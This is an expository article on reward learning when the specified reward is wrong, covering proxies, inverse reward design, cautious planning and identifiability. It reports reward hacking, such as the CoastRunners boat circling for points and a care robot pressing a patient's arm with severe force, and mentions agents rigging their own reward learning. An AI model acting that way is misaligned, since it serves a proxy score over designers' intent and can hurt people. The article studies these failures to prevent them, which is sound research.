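# Desiderata for reward learning when the specified reward is wrong

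## Reward functions, proxies and the properties asked of a learner

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function, and somebody has to supply it. In reward learning, a program infers the reward function from evidence about what people want, such as a formula written by an engineer, a demonstration, or a choice between two examples. The evidence usually contains mistakes, and so do the program's assumptions about how it was produced. A designer therefore has to decide what the learner should do when its evidence is partly wrong.

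### A robot and a rug

A robot starts in the middle of the left column of a three-by-three grid and has to reach the middle of the right column, where the episode ends. A rug covers the centre cell. The robot moves one cell at a time, never diagonally.

This is a small Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states (here the cells), a set of actions (the moves), a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the total reward that a policy collects. For tasks with no fixed end, designers usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so that the total stays finite.

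Much of the theory assumes that reward is linear in features. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), which studies what to believe when two reward functions conflict, also makes this assumption. The reward is r = θ·f(s), where f(s) lists measured facts about state s and θ gives each fact a weight. If the robot's features are "on the rug", "at the goal" and a constant 1 that counts time, with true weights of −5, 10 and −1, the sensible routes compare as follows.

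| Route | Rug cells | Goal cells | Cells visited | Return | Return if the rug weight were −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Around it, above or below | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the true weights the robot should go around. With a rug weight of −1 it should walk straight across.

The three columns of counts give each route's feature expectations, which are the expected totals of each feature under a policy. A robot that tosses a coin at the start to choose between rug and detour has feature expectations of 0.5, 1 and 4, and an expected return of 3.5. Abbeel and Ng (2004) defined the discounted form of feature expectations in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Since expected return is θ multiplied by the feature expectations, a policy that nearly matches an expert's feature expectations must also nearly match the expert's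 return, for any true weights of bounded size. Their algorithm could therefore perform about as well as the expert without recovering the expert's reward function.

Feature expectations lose some information. The detour above the rug and the detour below it have identical counts, though they share only their first and last cells. If the paint in the top row is wet and no feature records wet paint, you cannot tell from the counts whether the robot drove through it. The occupancy measure is more detailed, giving the share of (discounted) time that a policy spends in each state and action. On either detour, ignoring discounting, the robot spends a fifth of its time in each of five cells. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, write it as μ(s,a) = (1−γ)·E[Σ γ^t·1{s_t = s, a_t = a}], where the factor 1−γ makes the shares add up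 to one. Return multiplied by 1−γ is then the average reward over the occupancy measure, for any reward function of states and actions, linear or not.

### How people write rewards, and how programs learn them

The true measure of success in a task is often sparse, giving 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so an agent that almost never succeeds learns almost nothing from it. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how experts instead use ad hoc trial and error to design a denser reward function, which gives more frequent feedback. Even people who do a task well struggle to write down its reward. In Abbeel and Ng's example of highway driving, a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes and distance from the curb. Both were competent drivers, but they did not believe they could state the weights.

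If a program learns the reward from people, nobody has to state the weights. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program takes a person's demonstrations of the task and looks for a reward function that would explain them. With comparisons, a person sees two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and picks the better one. With ratings, the person grades one trajectory at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good.

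Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many such kinds of evidence fit one formula. The person picks an option c from a set C, each option corresponds to some behaviour of the robot, and better behaviour is exponentially more likely to be picked:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random; as β grows, they almost always take the best option. With β = 1, a person choosing between the two routes in the table picks the detour with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or about 95 percent. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward from the observed choice. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of that choice under the function, then normalizes. The result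 is the reward posterior, a probability distribution over possible true rewards. Its support is the set of rewards that still have nonzero probability.

Some kinds of evidence rule out more rewards than others. If a very reliable person prefers the detour, and each step has a reward of −1, then the rug weight must be −2 or lower. This comparison cuts the space of weights in two, but it gives no information about the goal because both routes reach it. A demonstration rules out more because it counts as a choice from every trajectory the person could have shown, including those that miss the goal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a small MDP and found that demonstrations left a narrower range of feasible rewards when feedback was limited to five queries. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left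 the narrower range because they can be made between any two trajectories.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a person comparing two options also cannot say that both are poor. Their method learns from ratings instead. It takes one trajectory from each grade, ranks them by predicted return, and penalises disagreement with the person's grades. They prove that if people grade without noise, the method keeps exactly the reward functions consistent with the ratings.

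### Why the result is a proxy

The true reward is the function that captures what the designer wants, and the learner never observes it directly. Any reward function that people write or programs learn in its place is a proxy reward, which agrees with the true reward in many situations and differs from it in others.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.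 Researchers call this reward hacking, a term with several competing formal definitions.

Learning the reward from people does not remove the gap between the specified reward and the true one. A reward model fitted to human comparisons approximates people's choices, not the unobserved true reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. When the people disagree, the learned reward also depends on whose answers engineers sampled and how they combined them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to language models rewarded by AI judges or automatic tests. For example, a test that checks only the final answer gives full reward to a correct guess.

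*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts the errors in proxies into three kinds and illustrates them with examples from road traffic.

- Misweighting: the proxy measures the right things but gives them the wrong importance. A city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, which lowers emissions, and its proxy counts acceleration for too little. The rug weight of −1 is an error of this kind.
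- Ontological error: the proxy uses a different concept for the same goal, such as average vehicle speed in place of average commute time. CoastRunners belongs here, since points for targets stood in for progress around the course.
- Wrong scope: the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

The second kind produced their most striking result. In a simulated highway merge, small neural networks trained for average speed learned to let a car join the traffic. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Vehicles on the main road, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. The average commute also got longer, because the car on the ramp never finished its trip.

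Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated environments. Five of them lowered the true reward: three of the four ontological errors, one of the four misweightings, and the single error of scope. Nine cases are too few to rank the three kinds of error by danger. One misweighting they counted as harmless, in an Atari game, lowered the true reward once training ran long enough. A harmful proxy also need not look bad beforehand, since most of the nine correlated positively with the true reward.

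### Errors in the reward and errors in reading the evidence

Pan's three kinds of misspecification all concern the reward itself. Researchers also use the word when a learner is wrong about how people produce evidence. Either error can occur without the other. A designer may write a bad reward that the learner correctly interprets as a rough hint, good enough for the situations the designer had in mind. Or a person may behave sensibly, given what they know and notice, while the learner draws the wrong conclusion from that behavior.

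Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give an everyday example of the latter. A shopper buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts without noticing the cheaper and fuller pack nearby. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both has the wrong set C in the formula, and will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, the median loss from such errors was zero in every class they tested, but some cases were very bad. In the worst of them, the learner moved towards the opposite of the true reward.

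The assumed decision rule can be wrong too. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward instead of a better one further away. A learner that assumes ordinary noisy rationality infers that the two rewards are worth about the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever eliminate such errors, because a full account of how preferences lead to behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology.

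The two errors can also share a cause. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) studies users who write a poor reward because they have mistaken beliefs about what the agent can do. A learner given those beliefs could infer from the reward what the users intended.

### Six properties

The properties a learner needs depend on its use. Skalse and Abate observe that a program must get the demonstrator's motives right if it is built to find out what someone wants, but not if it is built only to imitate behaviour. Six properties matter most for a learner that finds out what someone wants and then acts on it.

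1. It should treat a stated reward as evidence about the true reward, not as the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out one way to do this, on the assumption that designers tend to choose a proxy that produces good behaviour in the environment where they developed it.

2. It should approach the true reward as data grow. Whether it can depends on identifiability, that is, on whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out the true reward. Larian and colleagues show that unlimited feedback in a single environment can still leave ambiguity. A rug weight of −3 and one of −50 both send the robot around the rug in the small grid, so its behaviour there cannot tell them apart; in a house where the detour takes twenty extra steps, the first sends it across and the second does not.

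3. It should tolerate errors in its model of the evidence, so that a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that this can fail badly: small biases in behaviour, if an adversary chooses them, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows no faster than in proportion to the error in the model.

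4. When its sources conflict, it should become less certain, and still have enough of a view to act on. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast and nearly always eats cake. Simply multiplying the two likelihoods works poorly here, because every candidate reward looks very improbable to one source or the other, and rescaling those tiny numbers yields a posterior that means little. Their paper breaks this property down into four formal desiderata.

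5. It should avoid catastrophe while it is still unsure. Waiting until all doubt has gone is no answer; nobody wants a household robot that must learn their taste in wall paint before it will bake a cake. The robot has to act now and preserve option value, the worth of remaining able to pursue any of several rewards once it knows more. Another approach is to plan for the worst candidate. If the rug weight might be −5 or −1, the detour returns 5 either way, while crossing might return only 2, so a robot that follows this rule goes around.

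6. It should not steer its own lessons. An agent that learns its reward while also pursuing it may gain by pushing the learning towards a reward that is easy to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process "unriggable" if it rules this out, and "uninfluenceable" if it works by learning facts about the environment.

These properties can conflict. If two sources both give the rug a weight of zero, a learner that trusts their agreement crosses it. A learner that allows for both being wrong in the same way has to hesitate here and everywhere else its sources agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the more a learner assumes its sources reveal about desirable behaviour, the less protection it has when they are wrong. Planning for the worst case also has drawbacks. The robot that goes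 around a rug with a true weight of −1 gives up one unit of return, and as the set of candidate rewards widens, more actions look disastrous under at least one of them.

Learning quickly can also conflict with the sixth property. In active reward learning, the agent chooses which questions to ask people to reduce its uncertainty about the true reward, and its choice affects what it comes to believe. A ban on all such influence would rule out useful questions as well as self-serving ones.

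## Inverse reward design: treating the written reward as evidence

An engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to stay off the grass where it can. She adjusts the reward function until the robot behaves well on her maps, which contain only dirt, grass and targets. She then deploys the robot somewhere with lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so the robot drives into it.

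In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the robot should interpret the reward function in light of the maps the engineer used. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy the better the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the training environment. If the engineer wanted the robot to avoid lava, she might still have written the same function, because she would have seen no difference on any of her maps. People interpret speech in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

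### The likelihood and its inversion

Inverse reward design (IRD) means working back from the proxy and the training environment to the true reward. Write p for the proxy's weights, w for a candidate set of true weights, and φ(p) for the feature expectations of a robot that optimises p in training. The true return of that behaviour is w·φ(p), and the assumption becomes:

P(p | w) = exp(β·w·φ(p)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β·w·φ(p′)), summed over every proxy p′ the designer could have written.

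This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues, with proxies as the options. Here β measures how good the designer is at picking proxies. Bayes' rule then gives the reward posterior, P(w | p) ∝ P(p | w)·P(w).

The likelihood depends on the proxy's weights only through the behaviour they produce in training. Two proxies that produce the same behaviour there therefore provide the same information, even if their weights differ.

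Suppose the robot from the rug example can also detect metal plates on the floor, though the training grid has none. The designer gives the goal 10, each cell −1 and the rug −5, and leaves the plate at 0. To keep the calculation small, assume the robot is certain of the goal and cell weights. The true rug weight may be −5 or −1, and the true plate weight may be −20 (a hot surface), 0, or 20 (a charging pad). This gives six candidate reward functions, equally likely at the start. The designer could have written any of the six, and β is 1.

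| True rug weight | True return, detour | True return, crossing | Likelihood of the proxy she wrote | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 2 | e⁵/(3e⁵ + 3e²) = 0.318 | 78% |
| −1 | 5 | 6 | e⁵/(3e⁵ + 3e⁶) = 0.090 | 22% |

The robot now favors a rug weight of −5. It has learned nothing about the plate, so each of the three possible plate weights keeps its probability of one third, including the zero that the designer wrote. With β = 5, the posterior probability of a rug weight of −5 rises above 99 percent, while the three plate weights stay at one third each.

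The numerator is e⁵ in both rows because the detour never touches the rug. All the information about the rug comes from the normalising constant, Z. If the rug weight were −1, a proxy that sends the robot straight across would have served the designer better than one that sends it around.

Z also takes the most computation. A real designer can choose among infinitely many proxies, and the program has to solve a planning problem for each one to find its φ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies and sums over those. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how the proxy would make it behave in training, treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations.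 Krasheninnikov and colleagues later built a method for two conflicting proxies, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, on the same assumption.

### Planning with the posterior

Suppose the robot now encounters a grid with a plate in the centre instead of a rug. The detour returns 5, while crossing returns −13, 7 or 27, depending on the plate's true reward weight.

A robot that takes the proxy literally crosses, because 7 is more than 5. A robot that maximises expected reward over the posterior also crosses, because the average return from crossing is still 7. Maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the average weights, so the uncertainty doesn't affect the choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used a risk-averse planner, which plans for the worst candidate in a sample of weights drawn from the posterior and so takes the detour.

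The rule has a flaw that expected reward does not have, which is that its choice can depend on where zero is set, and rewards have no natural zero. Adding the same constants to the features of every option changes no preference under any candidate, but it can change which option has the best worst case. If the detour is set to 0, crossing is worth −18, 2 or 22, so the robot takes the detour to avoid a possible −18. If crossing is set to 0, the detour is worth 18, −2 or −22, so the robot, with the same posterior, crosses the plate to avoid a possible −22.

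The planner thus needs a baseline, and the choice matters. The paper compares three:

- The starting state. A robot that is very unsure stays where it is.
- The average features from training. An unsure robot tries to reproduce what it would have encountered there.
- A measure of how much reward the environment offers in total under each candidate.

The training features worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because their training and test maps were similar, so a route much like the old ones usually existed. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step than once for the whole trajectory, because with a small sample, one set of weights may penalise lava and another some other hazard, while no single set penalises both.

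Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, make the degree of caution adjustable. Their planner maximises

λ × (expected return) + (1 − λ) × (average return over the worst cases),

where the worst cases might be the worst 5 percent of the posterior. With λ = 1 it ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it looks only at the bad tail. In the plate example, the robot crosses only if λ is above 0.9. They tried the method on a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts, where neglect is usually cheap but occasionally ruinous. At λ = 1 the planner never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones.

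A second experiment also shows the effect of the baseline. A demonstrator had walked only on white cells, and the planner had to decide whether to take a short cut over red ones. When Brown and colleagues scored the most cautious planner on its own return, it cut through a red cell, because white cells might also have negative reward and the short cut crossed fewer of them. When they scored it relative to the demonstrator's return, it avoided red cells entirely. Planners can apply similar caution to uncertainty about how the world works.

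### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. They compared a robot that optimised the proxy literally with robots that used IRD and the worst-case planner, and counted how many runs entered lava.

The side-effect condition was the plate example on a larger map. The robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava, but encountered no lava in training. The reward-hacking condition used two sensors, each with its own features for grass, dirt and target. The sensors always agreed in training, but on the test maps the first read lava as grass and the second read it as a target. A robot that relies on the second sensor to find targets heads for lava when the lava is closer than the real target. Under IRD, a reward that relies on the first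 sensor is just as likely as one that relies on the second, so the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors identify as one. IRD reduced visits to lava in both conditions.

Two harder conditions removed the terrain labels. Each cell instead produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. In one condition, she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target. IRD still kept the robot out of the lava, with results close to those of the easier conditions. In the other, she trained a classifier to label each cell as one of the three familiar terrains and defined her reward on the labels. Every method then did much worse. The classifier often labelled at least one lava cell as a target, and the robot had to reason about its uncertainty from labels that omitted much of what made lava look unusual.

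These results show that combining the posterior with the cautious planner works in small worlds. They do not show how much each part contributed, because the literal robot had neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose the planner's settings in a preliminary comparison on side-effect and reward-hacking features, the same two kinds they used in the easier conditions.

### Asking the designer

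From a single proxy reward, the robot learns which behaviour is best in training but little about how the alternatives rank. *Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates this with a program that buys plane tickets. A traveller tunes the program's reward until it picks a $7 nonstop flight. She also dislikes overnight flights, but the program never wrongly chooses one, so she forgets to penalise them. Even a person who saw her reward could not tell how she would choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one.

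The method replaces the one big choice with a series of small ones. The program offers the designer a handful of reward functions, asks which would do best in the training environment, and updates the posterior with the IRD likelihood. If every option is flawed, her answer ranks flawed behaviours against each other. In the ticket example, the program offers one reward that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. The program chooses each question to maximise the expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the true reward. It can also ask the designer to set one or a few weights while the others stay fixed.

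The researchers tested this on simulated ticket purchases and on a ten-by-ten grid with 20 hot or cold objects. They measured regret, the return lost compared with the best possible behaviour, in 100 new environments. Small questions chosen at random overtook ordinary IRD after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did substantially better than random ones. The test was generous because the simulated designer chose its answers using the same formula and the same β that the program used to interpret them.

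The program cannot learn the weight of a feature that the training environment lacks, however many questions it asks. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addresses this by collecting environments that the agent encounters in use, grouping them into batches, and asking the designer each question once for every environment in the batch. In his experiments, which also used a simulated designer, regret under the earlier method came close to zero after about 50 answers but never reached it. With batches, the program found the exact reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the batch sizes, or about 40 when each batch introduced new features. Liampas also tried asking for only one answer per batch to save people work, but the posterior never settled on a single reward.

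Waiting for the agent to meet a new feature in use is risky. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the robot searches a large set of simulated environments during development, shows the designer the one it expects to learn most from, and asks her to revise the reward. In a simplified driving task, it proposed roads that looked easy, including a nearly empty one on which the current reward caused a crash. Fourteen robotics experts wrote rewards that led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, when they worked with these proposals than when they worked with random roads or the most crowded ones. Such a robot could show its designer a room with a metal plate in it, if the simulator included plates.

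### Do designers behave this way?

Designers do work by trial and error, as IRD assumes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports trial-and-error tuning in all eight publications whose authors described how they designed their rewards. It is harder to tell whether the resulting reward is close to the best choice for the environments the designer had in mind.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how 30 people trained in reinforcement learning wrote rewards for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid hunger for as many steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Of the submitted rewards, 83 percent led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, compared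 with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for IRD, since many rewards led to the right behaviour in some layouts but not in others.

Seventeen percent of these trained people chose a reward that failed even in the easy layouts. Their errors had a common cause. Most participants scored each state by how good it seemed and overlooked that reward adds up over time, and one wrote a reward under which the best plan was to drink water forever. The IRD likelihood allows for mistakes, but treats them as random slips that are rarer the more true reward they lose. A shared misunderstanding of what reward means does not fit that model. Suppose the true rug weight in the earlier example is −1 and the designer wrote −5 through a mistake of this kind. The robot gives the wrong value a probability of 78 percent, or over 99 percent if it assumes she is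 more reliable and sets β to 5.

One remedy is to make the designer's job easier. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward for each training environment, then combined the rewards by multiplying their IRD likelihoods. They compared this with the usual practice of writing one reward for all the environments, testing 30 people on gridworlds and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Writing separate rewards took 51 percent less time on average and led to 70 percent less regret in new environments. In the gridworlds, IRD also improved the single rewards. Ratner and colleagues planned with the average of the posterior, so this gain came from the inference rather than from caution, which the Lavaland experiment could not show. However, the participants had an easier task than most designers because the researchers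 showed them the behaviour to aim for.

The designer is increasingly a language model. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes reward functions as code, trains a policy on each and revises the most successful. In one run, eight candidate rewards for a button-pressing task produced success rates from 0 to 89 percent. This loop closely resembles the IRD assumption, except that many of these systems select on a benchmark score, which is itself a proxy. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least three quarters of the available score, and two human raters judged all nine unnatural. In a simulated care task, a robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. IRD applied to a reward selected this way would at best recover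 the benchmark score.

When the proxy reward already fails during training, people can correct it by judging behaviour directly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), people compare trajectories from the policy trained on the proxy with trajectories from a reference policy, and the method changes the proxy only where it mistakenly gave high reward.

### Missing features and too much caution

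IRD handles a feature that exists but never appeared in training, such as the metal plate. It has more trouble when no available feature captures what matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives terrain as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of these values expresses "avoid lava, prefer dirt to grass", so the true reward is outside the set of candidates and IRD can't infer it from any amount of evidence.

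The robot may not detect that the true reward is missing from the candidates it considers. In one experiment in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the true reward depended on combinations of features, but the program considered only weighted sums. Its posterior narrowed as usual, and its regret stayed high. A cautious planner gives little protection against this error, because it guards only against candidates that the posterior still contains. He and Dragan show that if the designer spots the gap and adds a feature, the program can still use the earlier proxies by recomputing the posterior from all of them with the new feature included.

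Even when the candidates are right, caution can stop a robot from acting at all. If plates filled the whole middle column and the baseline were the starting cell, the robot would never leave that cell. Staying would be worth 0, because subtracting the starting cell's features also cancels the cost of time, while crossing might be worth −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot which avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to solve this problem.

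In Liampas's experiments, the cautious planner earned much less reward than an ordinary one while the program was still unsure of the reward, but it caught up as the program received answers. Subtracting a modest penalty for variance worked better than planning for the worst case. He warns that a heavy penalty could make a robot prefer a harmful action whose reward it is sure of to a useful one whose reward it doubts.

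## Whether learning can reach the true reward

In Liampas's experiments, the program eventually found the exact reward. Two problems can prevent this, no matter how much data a learner collects. Several reward functions may explain the data equally well, so no observation can distinguish between them. The learner may also assume the wrong relationship between what people want and what they do, in which case more data only makes it more confident in a wrong reward.

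### Rewards that no data can tell apart

In the grid with the rug, now with a discount factor of 0.9, we could add 9 to the robot's reward whenever it enters the top middle cell and subtract 10 whenever it leaves. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is worth 9 at the moment of entry and cancels the addition. The new reward function looks quite different from the old one, but every route has the same return as before. We therefore couldn't tell which of the two the robot had by watching it, however long we watched.

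This change is an example of potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Here, Φ is 10 in the top middle cell and 0 elsewhere.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function escape detection under each common kind of data. They treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward function into data. With unlimited data, the learner finds some reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*), where R* is the true reward, but it may not find R* itself. Besides shaping, two other changes matter:

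- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action and leaves the action's expected reward alone. If an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability, paying 4 for one and 0 for the other comes to the same as paying 2 for each.

| What the learner observes, without limit | Changes it cannot detect |
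|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, including every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Noisily rational behaviour with a known β | Shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; changes to moves the robot can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible moves |
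| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Changes to impossible moves; positive scaling; in some environments, more |

People who make mistakes can give more information than people who don't. With β = 1, a person picks a route that is better by 1 about 73 percent of the time and a route that is better by 3 about 95 percent of the time, so the rate of mistakes shows how much better one route is. A person who never errs picks the better route every time in both cases, which shows only which route is better. Mistakes add this information only if they follow the assumed formula and the person answers the same question many times.

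The remaining ambiguity is often harmless. If the robot needs only an optimal policy for the environment that produced the data, almost any source in the table is enough, because shaping, scaling and redistribution all preserve the optimal policies there. Error-free comparisons are the exception when outcomes are uncertain, because they can show that someone prefers A to B and B to C, but not whether she would take B over a coin toss between A and C.

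The same ambiguity can do great harm in a new environment. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) imagine a slippery grid on which a robot that steers right moves right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Both average 1 for steering right on the slippery grid, so behaviour there cannot distinguish them. On a dry grid, where the robot always goes straight, the first function gives 1 for steering right and the second gives −1.

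Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any expected rewards assigned in the new environment to the state-action pairs whose outcomes differ from the old one, some reward function produces exactly those values and still matches the true reward in the old environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. Rewards that depend only on the state and the action cannot be redistributed in this way, though a form of shaping is still possible.

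Data from several environments reduce the ambiguity, as does combining data sources that have different gaps. A narrow set of candidate rewards also helps. A robot whose only reward features are the rug, the goal and time cannot represent a bonus for one particular cell, so the problem in the shaping example does not arise. But the true reward may lie outside a narrow set, as it may in inverse reward design when features are missing.

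### A wrong model of behaviour

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how people's rewards lead to their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022) drop that assumption in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write g for the real link between reward and behaviour, and f for the link the learner assumes. The learner observes g(R*), the behaviour produced by the true reward R*, and infers a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*). They call f robust to g if every such R_H is equivalent to R*. They also require that f lead to an equivalent reward when f is correct, and that people never do anything f treats as impossible.

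Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that rewards meet the stricter standard exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

Whichever standard you choose, f is robust to g only if people who want R* behave just as f would predict for some equivalent reward. Skalse and Abate used this condition to work out which errors the three most common models tolerate. Below, Q(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

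| Model the learner assumes | Errors tolerated if the optimal policies must match | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: people take only the best actions | None | None, and the model fails even when it is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational: the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β·Q(s,a)) | Any pattern of mistakes in which the best actions remain the most frequent and every action has some chance | A wrong β |
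| Maximum causal entropy: people maximise reward plus α times the randomness of their choices | No simple description | A wrong α |

The optimal model fails the stricter test because two rewards can share a best route but rank the other routes differently. The best route goes around the rug whether the rug weight is −3 or −50. Wandering through 21 cells returns −11 under either weight, while crossing the rug returns 4 with a weight of −3 and −43 with a weight of −50. Crossing is therefore better than wandering under the first weight and worse under the second.

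The Boltzmann-rational model allows for a much wider range of human failings, at least under the weaker standard, but not all of them. It does not cover a short-sighted person who keeps walking to the nearer, worse reward, because that person takes the wrong action most of the time.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about how the environment works. In 2022, Skalse and Abate wrote that a nearly correct discount factor would presumably lead to a nearly correct ranking, but they left this for later work.

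### How much damage a small error can do

To answer that question, Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper uses a distance between reward functions called STARC. They remove the effects of shaping and redistribution from both rewards, rescale them to the same size and measure the gap. Comparing the original numbers directly would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by a hundred changes its values greatly but not how it ranks policies, and a tiny reward is numerically close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. The STARC distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike and 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards lie near 0.5, so a learner with an error of 0.5 has done little better than picking a reward at random.

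By this measure, a learner with the wrong discount factor has no guarantee better than 0.5, however small the error. The top middle cell shows why. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.9 and the person's factor is 0.95. At 0.9, the bonus of 9 and the charge of 10 cancel, so the learner cannot tell whether the true reward includes them. At 0.95, the charge counts for 9.5, which leaves a loss of 0.5. If both are multiplied by 100, they still cancel at 0.9, but the loss at 0.95 grows to 50. If the two discount factors are closer together, a larger bonus and charge produce the same loss. Published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so an exact match is unlikely. Skalse and Abate prove the same result for errors about how the environment works, through the same mechanism as in the slippery grid.

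Small errors in the observed behaviour can be worse still. If one route returns 5.00 and a second returns 5.01, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks the second route 50.25 percent of the time. If the returns were swapped, she would pick it 49.75 percent of the time. An error of half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward, there is no guarantee that the learned reward is within a distance less than 1 of the true reward if the observed behaviour is off by even an arbitrarily small amount. Ruling out tiny rewards doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward large without strengthening the preferences. In the two-route example, however, acting on the wrong preference would lower the person's return by only 0.01.

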